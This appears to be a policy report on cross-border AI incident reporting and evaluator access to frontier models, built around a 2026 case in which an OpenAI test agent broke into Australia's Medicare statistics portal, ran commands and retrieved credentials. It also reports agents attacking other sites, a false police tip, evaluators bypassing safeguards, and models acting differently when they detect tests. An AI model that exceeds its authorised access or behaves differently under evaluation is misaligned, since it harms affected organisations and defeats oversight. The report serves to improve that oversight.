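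Operators sometimes cheat, so inspectors also visit and take their own samples. Neighbours may complain about a smell or dead fish. Each of these sources increases *p* in the calculation above, which makes honest reporting cheaper even when the fine is moderate.

AI developers face much weaker checks. They do not need a permit to train a model or test it internally, and California does not require them to monitor their agents during tests, although OpenAI has asked for such a rule. Outsiders notice only some incidents. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but the State Department apparently did not realise that an AI model had sent it 20 visa applications until Anthropic contacted it.

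In one respect, however, an AI inspector could have an easier job than an environmental one, because a developer can keep a complete record of what its agents did, while a river carries pollution away. Suppose one test run in a thousand contains an unreported incident. An inspector who examined 3,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming the logs were complete and the inspector recognised an incident on seeing it. Anthropic's own review in July covered more than 141,000 runs, so a check of this size is feasible with automated help.

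The European Commission comes closest to having the necessary powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse. It could use these powers to ask for a random sample of logs as well as the incidents a company has chosen to describe. The US Center and the British institute would need new legislation or a developer's agreement to do the same.

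## Passing AI incident reports between countries

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal with spending data from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, when OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

The agent was meant to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of the incident. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of public products. It had trouble finding the figures and found a way into the non-public part of the service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI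 found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records. Other agents retrieved data from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and from Victoria's health department.

### Ninety-two days

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian, adds the dates when Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, told the Australian Signals Directorate about the breach and when it first contacted OpenAI. The directorate is the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

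| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI e-mails the public inbox | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia finds the e-mail in its daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
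| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| By 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

Australia's AI institute heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. Apparently nobody noticed it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then kept the information to itself for 29 days, and passing it from one part of the Australian government to another took nine more.

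OpenAI waited to tell the government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). The company now considers this a mistake. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee it was "better to inform even with partial information" and to use the right channels, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also offers to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

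### Where a channel could have saved time

No other government is known to have heard about the Medicare breach before Australia did, so a channel between authorities would not by itself have shortened OpenAI's 29 days of silence. It could have done so if the company's home country had also had a reporting duty. If the US government had demanded immediate disclosure in August instead of October, and OpenAI had complied, US officials could have alerted Australia roughly four weeks before the e-mail arrived.

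An even earlier opportunity came in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of that breach, which also led it to review its earlier tests and find the Medicare case. In late July, the EU authorities could have warned other countries that OpenAI's test agents had reached the open internet and that operators of public websites should check their logs. Services Australia might still have found nothing. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the agency might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the e-mail.

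The nine-day delay arose inside the Australian government. The AI Safety Institute represents Australia in the AI institutes' network, but it was among the last to learn of the incident. Each country therefore needs a single contact point that its agencies notify first. Otherwise, foreign partners will wait for news that their counterpart does not have.

A warning from Australia could also have helped other countries. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that agents had made crude hacking attempts against websites of the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. Officials in both countries reported no sign of a successful breach. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If Australia had sent a short message on 12 September, officials abroad would have had more than a week to search their logs before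 the story became public.

### What governments have proposed

Singapore's plan is the most detailed. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, presented it on 28 October at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that 22 countries and the European Commission attended. Participants would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and test the process before considering a wider scheme. Wong wanted small groups of interested countries to lead the work and build on existing efforts.

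The pilot would cover serious failures and near misses that governments, businesses and other users of AI encounter, even if existing laws do not require a report. Wong justified this by saying that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. The Medicare case does not quite fit this description, because Services Australia was not using OpenAI's model when it became a target. The pilot's categories should explicitly include people and organisations affected by somebody else's agent.

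Norway and Finland announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. EconoTimes noted that their statement included no timetable and no confirmation that anyone had accepted the pilot. The Paris declaration in November did not create a mechanism either.

The American proposal to China is much narrower. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify, since Albanese called its effect on privacy minor. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, which ended without a formal agreement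 on AI. They argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Experience with military hotlines supports their argument. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework for AI incidents that others could use. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, describe the event, the harm and the AI system involved. Filing a report is voluntary. The OECD calls an event an *incident* if it leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, and a *hazard* if it could plausibly do so. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted its guidance on serious incidents with high-risk AI systems to fit with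 the OECD's work.

The OECD also runs an incident monitor, whose software collects and groups news reports. It shows researchers trends but cannot warn anyone about an event that journalists have not yet discovered. The Medicare breach could not have appeared there before the press learned of it in September.

| Proposal or system | Events covered | Participants | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot | Serious failures and near misses that users of AI encounter | Any interested country | Expert talks to follow, without a timetable |
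| US notification mechanism | AI incidents that could affect national security | United States and China | No formal agreement at the September summit |
| OECD reporting framework | Incidents and hazards | Any government or organisation that chooses to use it | Available since February 2025; voluntary |
| OECD incident monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Open to the public | In operation since 2023 |

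### A minimal exchange in three messages

None of these schemes yet gives government officials a form, a deadline and a contact to send reports to. Aviation, which Wong used as a model, has all three. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the country where an accident happens must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured. A preliminary report normally follows within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within 12 months. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, sets similar stages for companies, with an early warning due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

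An exchange of AI incident reports could start with three messages. The deadlines in the table are suggestions, which a pilot could test.

| | Urgent alert | Structured report | Follow-up with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Case number; developer and model, if known; what the AI system did; dates to search for; how certain the sender is; recommended action | Dates of the event, its discovery, the notice to the authority and the notice to partners; the system's task, tools and safeguards; harm; disputed facts; withheld facts | Cause; corrections; repairs; what partners found in their own systems; advice |
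| Deadline | 24 hours after an agency has good reason to take the case seriously | 14 days after the alert | 90 days after the alert, even if the investigation is still open |
| Recipients | Every participating country | Countries with affected organisations, the developer's home country and institutes testing similar models | Every participating country, plus a public summary |
| Onward use | Recipients may warn operators at risk but not publish | Recipients keep it within the authority and do not use it to impose penalties without the sender's consent | Anyone may use the summary; the sender controls the rest |
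| Contact | A duty officer, available day and night | A case officer and a technical specialist | The same case officer and a deputy |

The alert has to go out before anyone is sure what happened, because its recipients only need enough information to search their own systems. It can be as short as the Belgian warning about the trailer in Antwerp. The sender should first confirm that the original notice is genuine, since anyone can sign an e-mail with OpenAI's name. A phone call to the developer would normally be enough. It was after nine in the evening in California when Services Australia found the e-mail, so the directory of contacts needs to include developers' duty officers.

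The structured report should reuse the OECD's criteria wherever possible, so that nobody has to learn new terms. It needs extra fields for incidents involving AI agents, especially for what the agent was asked to do, which tools and internet access it had, and which safeguards were off. The sender should mark each empty field "unknown" or "withheld". Otherwise, a recipient cannot tell whether a sender who leaves out the cause doesn't know it or doesn't want to reveal it.

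Rules on onward use are easier to follow if everyone knows them in advance. Cyber response teams already label messages with the Traffic Light Protocol. "Red" information is only for the individual recipients, "amber" may go to people in the recipient's organisation and to its clients if they need to know, "green" may circulate within the wider professional community, and "clear" has no restriction. An alert could be labelled amber, with website operators counting as the recipient's clients. This would be a form of originator control, because the sender would choose the label and so give most permissions in advance.

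The restriction on penalties is more controversial. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes the 18 recommendations of an official review of the Medicare case, all of which the government accepted. One is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that companies voluntarily give its cybersecurity agencies. Such a protection would help a company much less if Australia forwarded its report to a country where a prosecutor could use it. Countries that receive a report through the exchange should therefore be bound by the same restriction. A foreign regulator could still investigate the event with its own powers, just as Bremen's officials could search the trailer themselves after a tip.

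Australia is also considering a duty to report, but the review sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

### The Medicare case in this format

In the next table, everything in italics is hypothetical. The rest comes from the published accounts, though officials may not have known all of it on the dates shown.

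| | Urgent alert | Structured report | Follow-up with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | *12 September* | *26 September* | *11 December at the latest* |
| Main content | An OpenAI model made a public reporting interface carry out instructions without an account or password | The model was researching medicine spending. It ran commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | OpenAI has blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages |
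| Dates of events | *Search logs from May to July* | Breach on 19 June; discovery by 12 August; notice on 10 September; *alert to partners on 12 September* | Official recommendations on 10 November |
| Certainty | Based on the company's e-mail; Services Australia has not yet confirmed it | The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September; experts dispute whether this was a hack | *Outside experts have compared the agent's logs with the portal's* |
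| Advice | *Check public data portals for unexpected commands* | *Check what internet access test agents have* | Report early, even with partial facts; *check tip-off inboxes at weekends* |
| Recipients | *All participating countries* | *United States, as OpenAI's home; Canada, because of the attempts on its archive; United Kingdom, because its institute tests OpenAI's models* | *All participating countries; summary for the public* |
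| Onward use | *Warn operators of similar portals; do not publish* | *Keep within the authority; no penalties without Australia's consent* | *Free use of the summary* |
| Contact | *Duty officer at the Signals Directorate* | *Garrett McDonald, chief information security officer at Services Australia, for technical questions* | *The same, with a deputy* |

The hypothetical alert's date is based on an official calling OpenAI on Friday 11 September and sending the message on Saturday. The agency actually started checking the e-mail's claim on Monday. Partners abroad would have received the alert three days before the Signals Directorate heard about the case and a week before Australia's AI institute did.

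In the e-mail, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of late September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. A recipient who had relied on the e-mail would have had no reason to change any passwords, so each message has to explicitly correct the previous one.

Officials would also have had to record the dispute about how to classify the event. According to Bot Mutiny, journalists at The Record examined archived versions of the portal and found that a March 2025 upgrade had enabled guest access, so the agent may partly have done what the website allowed. Their analysis came before OpenAI's fuller statement and did not address the commands or credentials. One country might classify the case as a cyberattack and another as a badly configured website. If both report what the agent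 did before they choose a category, a third country can still compare the cases.

### One protocol or 253 agreements

Governments could also arrange all this through bilateral agreements. A group of *n* members would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, one for each pair, so the AI institutes' network, with ten members, would need 45. The 23 parties at the October meeting (22 countries and the Commission) would need 253.

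| | 10 members | 23 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | 45 | 253 |
| Conversions between national forms | 90 | 506 |
| Conversions to and from a common form | 20 | 46 |
| New agreements when one more joins | 10 | 23 |

The second row is twice the first because officials have to convert reports in both directions. If Japan and Canada use different categories, officials have to work out how a Japanese report fits the Canadian form and vice versa. With a common form, each member only has to convert between its own form and the common one.

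Bilateral agreements also make it harder to pass information on to a third country. For example, Australia might send Canada a report under an agreement that allows warnings to website operators, and Canada might want to forward it to the UK under an agreement that does not. Canadian officials would then have to compare the two sets of conditions before warning the UK, probably with a lawyer's help, which could delay the warning if the report arrives at a weekend.

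The figure of 253 overstates the work a little, because some pairs would have nothing to exchange and the EU countries among the participants already share some rules. A common protocol would not change any country's secrecy laws, so each government would still have to check what it can legally send. Countries that trust each other could add their own bilateral agreements for the most sensitive material, such as complete transcripts.

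### Who should run it

The *AI institutes' network* has the best technical case for passing on incident reports. Its members understand how models behave and can test whether a problem found in one model also occurs in another. They also know one another from joint tests, and the UK already coordinates their work. But the network has no mandate for incidents, and its members are mostly small research bodies that are not staffed around the clock, so Australia's institute would have been a poor channel for receiving news of the Medicare breach.

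*Cyber response teams* in government and industry handle computer attacks, many of them working around the clock. Several hundred belong to a global forum called FIRST, which maintains the Traffic Light Protocol. The teams have sent each other warnings for more than 30 years, and European teams must by law tell other affected EU countries about significant incidents. In the Medicare case, the Signals Directorate learned of the incident about four days before the AI institute did. But these teams look for a technical flaw, repair it and close the case, so they would have little interest in why a model exceeded its limits, or in an incident without a break-in, such as the false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police.

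The OECD already has definitions, a reporting form and permanent staff, and its work would continue if one government lost interest. Kenya and Singapore are not members, but they could still use the framework. The OECD's slow procedures would matter little for publishing lessons after 90 days, but they make it badly suited to sending an urgent warning at a weekend.

A *new group* could start with the countries that want to take part and have a mandate for incidents from the start. It could include Norway and Finland, which do not belong to the AI institutes' network in their own right, and could stop after a year if the pilot failed. But it would have no staff, secure system or shared history, and officials would have another contact list to keep up to date. Wong's own advice was to avoid duplicating existing work.

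The cyber response teams should probably carry the alerts, because only they already have people on duty at all hours. Each team would immediately copy the alert to its country's AI institute, which would write the structured report. The countries in Singapore's pilot could decide the rules, and the OECD could maintain the categories and publish the lessons. This division creates handovers, which caused a nine-day delay inside the Australian government, so one case officer should stay responsible for each case from the alert to the follow-up. If governments want a single operator, the cyber response teams are still the safest choice, because a warning is useless to an organisation that has already been attacked, whereas somebody can correct a poor classification later.

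### Duplicate, late and sanitised reports

Duplicate reports are likely because one set of test runs can affect many organisations. If each of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI contacted reported its case in its own country, the exchange might appear to contain over 100 separate incidents. The exchange's operator should count affected organisations and underlying test runs separately, and look for possible matches among reports with the same developer and overlapping dates. Officials should check these matches before merging them, since OpenAI ran many agents at the same time and two similar reports could describe different failures.

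The dates in the structured report show who was late. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and 29 to report it, and the hypothetical alert would have followed two days later. Only those last two days measure the speed of the exchange. An operator who published just the total would blame officials for the company's delay, or overlook the officials' delay because the company's was so much longer. The OECD's monitor provides an outside check. If a serious case appears in the news before an alert arrives, either the alert was too late or the case never reached a contact point. The operator can also send a test alert on a Saturday night and count how many countries reply within an hour.

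Sanitised reports are harder to recognise, since a report can be accurate and still omit the most useful facts. One sign is a sender that marks the cause as "withheld" much more often than others do. Another is a difference between the developer's account and the affected organisation's, so the case officer should collect the two separately before anyone compares them. Reporting thresholds can also hide part of a case. OpenAI told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' activity only on 24 September, because it thought the access had been consistent with public use. But agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, and according to documents Information Age examined, the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing there. A report limited to the successful breach would have omitted the failed attempt just before it.

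## Giving other countries' evaluators access to models

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, but finding a dangerous ability before a model is released requires testing it before then. According to public records, only two members of the AI institutes' network regularly test unreleased models. The other eight depend on what those two can share with them, unless they find a way to run their own tests.

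### Who has access now

The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that promised it access to major new models before and after their release. That November, it and the British institute published a joint pre-deployment test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) counted the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration between institutes. The network's own first exercise had not needed a developer's consent, because NIST and its partners used an open model.

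The two institutes separately tested the models' skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development, each using its own methods, and gave their findings to the developer before release. They also tested Claude's safeguards and found that they could routinely get around them.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes more access to their safeguards. They shared several versions of their safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, along with details of the design and known weaknesses, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. But evaluators often had little time. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for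 most evaluations.

By May 2026 the US Center had agreements with five developers. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that the Center's tests, however rigorous, are not independent of industry influence. The British institute has found dozens of weaknesses in unreleased models, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill.

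On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official's reason, "they're American companies". The official called this the policy for every new frontier model, which might also explain why Anthropic had reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier that month. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) repeated the report without confirmation from the White House or the companies. A developer's home government can therefore interrupt a foreign institute's access by asking the developer to withhold a model, even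 if no law forbids the test.

Other members have much less access to models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes a memorandum on research and testing between the Canadian institute and Cohere, a Canadian developer. The note does not mention access before release.

| Member | Known arrangements with developers | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
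| United States | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Yes, under those agreements |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary access from OpenAI and Anthropic; research memorandum with Google DeepMind | Yes, if the developer submits the model |
| European Union | Legal powers under the AI Act | No published routine |
| Canada | Memorandum with Cohere | None known |
| Singapore | Pilot with Google | None known; the pilot used a released model |
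| Australia, France, Japan, Kenya, Republic of Korea | General cooperation agreements in some cases | None known |

The memorandum with Google DeepMind appears among the featured work on the AI Security Institute's home page.

### What each kind of access reveals

Access can range from a chat window to a copy of the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator has to use both. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). *White-box* access lets the evaluator see and change the model's internal states.

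| Kind of access | What an evaluator can learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks | Little beyond bad publicity |
| Safeguards removed | The most the model can do, and how much the safeguards help | Somebody uses the unprotected model for an attack |
| Internal signals | Hidden abilities and more precise scores | Clues to the model's design or, in extreme cases, its weights |
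| Fine-tuning | What a determined user could train the model to do | Methods for defeating its safeguards leak |
| Documents | Whether the developer's own tests support its claims | Competitors learn trade secrets, or attackers learn about the safeguards |
| Staff time | Why a test failed, and how to get the best out of the model | Engineers have less time for their own work |

Internal signals such as *log-probabilities*, which show how likely a model is to choose each possible next token, can save evaluators a lot of testing. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time. An evaluator who can only ask questions has to repeat this one, and after 100 attempts the standard error is still about 4.6 percentage points. With log-probabilities, a single query can give the 30 per cent directly. This works well for short answers but not for an agent's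 long series of actions. Developers hesitate to release log-probabilities because they can also help an outsider work out the size of parts of the model.

Such signals have become more important because models that recognise a test may behave differently outside it, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. Internal signals might show that a model has recognised the test, but not, by themselves, how it would behave elsewhere.

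Staff time also affects results. After an early audit by the evaluator now called METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known METR's approach. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need more secrecy, and they quote Anthropic's experience as a counterargument. They reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information, which would let them work better without revealing their methods.

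Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels:

- **Level 1:** queries, versions without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, basic documents and at least 20 business days.
- **Level 2:** all of this plus log-probabilities, fine-tuning and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests.
- **Level 3:** full access to the model's internals and the developer's complete test reports, with more than 20 business days.

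They think developers can already reach Level 2. In practice, a test lasting less than a week falls short even of Level 1. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator with time for only 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it.

An institute abroad does not always need the highest level of access. To test whether a model gives harmful advice in Swahili, Kenya's evaluators mainly need query access and enough time. An institute testing whether a model is hiding its abilities has a much better case for requesting access to its internals.

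### The double privacy problem

Developers want to protect their models, and evaluators want to protect their test questions, which may be dangerous in themselves or end up in the next model's training data.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem: the model's owner and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need internal signals that the owner considers secret, while the owner wants to watch a test that the evaluator would rather keep private, to make sure that nobody misuses the model.

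Bucknall and colleagues draw their warning about revealing too much about a test from environmental regulation. Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs to recognise the official emissions test, and changed how the car's emission controls worked outside it. They suggest that the company could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the procedure. AI developers could do the same more easily, because they usually know when a test is taking place and the model stays on their own servers.

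Evaluators normally reach an unreleased model through the developer's servers, so the developer could record every question. It can promise not to, but the evaluator has no good way to check. The evaluator also can't insist on better terms, because the developer can withdraw from a voluntary test.

A neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets could solve the problem if both trusted it. A newer option is a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. Google tried this in 2026 with the Singapore institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that evaluators previously had to hand over their questions or the developer had to hand over its model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double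 Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it, which gives that party the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
2. Both check a signed digital fingerprint of the software inside the enclave.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, each with the necessary code.
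4. Each reviews the other's code, which may have secret parts blacked out. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations that cannot send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever of them they have agreed should receive them.

Singapore's institute and AVERI both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights. Singapore's institute used private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore, and AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed. These tests went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes that trial, which used only public material: an old model, GPT-2, and a small sample of a biology dataset.

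Encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort, according to Trask and colleagues, who also acknowledge gaps in the protection. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code. Outsiders could not rebuild some of the software to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Evaluators therefore still had to trust Google at several points. The test also used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many. The method looks promising for fixed sets of secret questions, but it has not yet been shown to work on the models that worry governments most.

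### Four ways to widen access

Members without their own agreements could ask an institute with better access to run their tests, or they could send experts to it, share a secure facility or rely on its results. The developer has a say in each case. Given the events of September 2026, an organiser should also ask the developer's home government early whether it objects.

| Arrangement | Who else must consent | Main cost | How it can go wrong |
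|---|---|---|---|
| The host institute runs another member's test | The host and the member that wrote the test | The host's staff time and computing | The host misunderstands the test or keeps postponing it |
| Visiting experts work on the host's premises | Both institutes and the host's security officials | Travel, salaries and security checks | A visitor leaks a secret, or a small institute misses its only specialist |
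| Several institutes share a secure facility | Every participating institute and the host government | Hardware, a building and permanent security staff | One break-in exposes everyone's material, or the host government shuts partners out |
| Members accept each other's results | Each institute that relies on them | Little per test, but years of work on standards | Everyone repeats one institute's mistake |

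#### Running another member's test

This is the easiest arrangement to start with, because no one new needs access to the model. The host can also act as the neutral intermediary between the developer and the member that wrote the questions. But if the host sends the questions through the developer's servers, the developer may still see them, so the agreement should specify whether the developer can keep them.

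Mistakes are harder to find from a distance, because a host might not notice a problem in another institute's test. The network's joint exercises suffered from cut-off answers, misleading translations and wrong file names. Both institutes should therefore try the test on an open model first. If their results agree, the host can run it on the unreleased model and send back as many of the logs as the developer permits.

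#### Visiting experts

An expert who travels to the host can correct a faulty test on the spot and take home what the host has learned. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, commits the United Kingdom and Canada to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They also plan to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, an intelligence partnership that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

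Close allies will find it easiest to give each other's evaluators access to models, because their officials often hold security clearances that the other side recognises. A Kenyan expert might wait months for the same access. The host could reduce the delay by giving visitors access to one model for a fixed period and letting them take out only results that a second person has checked.

#### A shared secure facility

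A permanent facility would suit white-box tests, which are the hardest to do remotely. Institutes could share expensive equipment and staff, and a developer would need to approve only one set of security measures. But the developer would have to trust every institute that used the building, and the building would attract spies.

Members would have to agree on whose law applies and who can refuse entry. If the facility were in the United States, the US government could shut out the British institute as easily as it asked companies to withhold models. Temporary enclaves offer most of the same benefits for questions and answers without requiring a building, and members should try them before spending money on one.

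#### Accepting each other's results

Chemical regulation offers a precedent. Since 1981 the OECD's members have had to accept safety data on chemicals from one another's laboratories if the tests followed agreed guidelines and good laboratory practice. Governments inspect the laboratories, and officials from other countries check the quality of those inspections. Each country can still decide for itself whether a chemical is safe.

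AI institutes are a long way from accepting each other's test results. The British and Canadian plan mentions common standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices, but it does not yet commit the two countries to accepting test results. The network's agreed advice on evaluations could become the equivalent of the chemical guidelines, but it does not cover agents or red-teaming. Peer reviews of the institutes could serve the same purpose as laboratory inspections.

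Relying on one institute also exposes every government to that institute's mistakes. If an institute has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and nine others accept its result without further testing, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten governments will be wrong. Provided the tests fail independently, a second test with the same error rate lowers this to 1 per cent, and a third lowers it to 0.1 per cent, a much smaller gain. Two institutes with different methods are therefore far better than one, but ten separate tests would mostly waste the developer's time.

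For now, most members would gain more from having a host run their tests than from a formal system for accepting each other's results. They can also learn which hosts do careful work. For high-stakes findings, they should ask for the data and a second test before adopting another institute's conclusion.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

More access does not guarantee better evidence. Companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that those evaluators produce useful results. Singapore's mathematics score in 2024 was faulty even though its institute had complete access to the model. An evaluator also needs a clear question, a sound method, enough time and the freedom to report an unwelcome answer.

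Evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors that use. Apollo therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as its employees. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

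Several companies took up the idea in September 2026. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. On 18 September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want companies to choose evaluators they do not own, govern or do other significant business with, and never to make payment depend on the findings. They also want several evaluators with different expertise, who keep full editorial control and publish their methods, findings and terms of access.

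OpenAI signed its first agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo, METR and the research company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The difference matters because an assessor who sees only what the company selects for a project may never learn about a problem elsewhere.

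Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators will be independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines a separate AI Evaluator Forum standard and finds that its employment checks miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The paper also describes a hypothetical evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he wants the company to invite him back, a motive that rules about ownership or payment would not remove.

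The British institute faces the same temptation, though it has published unflattering results. Longer agreements would help, such as one in which a developer promises access to all its major models for three years and can withdraw only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. If the developer refused a test, the institute could publish the refusal.

Embedded evaluators will help other countries only if they can share what they find. Most are private organisations bound by a contract with the company, and the contract might not mention foreign governments. AI institutes should ask for the terms to be public and for the right to question the evaluators. A small institute could learn more from one frank conversation with an evaluator who has spent months inside a company than from a week of its own tests.

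### Who holds the right of entry

Environmental authorities rarely have to negotiate access in this way, because foreign colleagues can enter under the local inspector's right of entry, as observers or advisers. The Dutch and Belgian inspectors who helped at the port of Tema had no powers in Ghana, but they could point out a suspicious load and leave the decision to Ghanaian officials. Similarly, IMPEL's review teams question an authority's staff but cannot give orders to the factories it regulates.

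The law can also let inspectors bring other people with them. In England, the Environment Act 1995 allows an inspector entering a site to bring anyone the enforcing authority has authorised. The owner cannot cancel the inspection on the grounds that they dislike the visitor.

The British and American AI institutes cannot offer a colleague the same help, because they need the developer's permission for their own access. An official from London who wants to bring someone from Tokyo has to ask the developer, which may refuse them both. The institutes should include terms for visitors in their agreements from the start, listing acceptable partner institutes and the conditions for each visit. They could then name the individual expert later without renegotiating.

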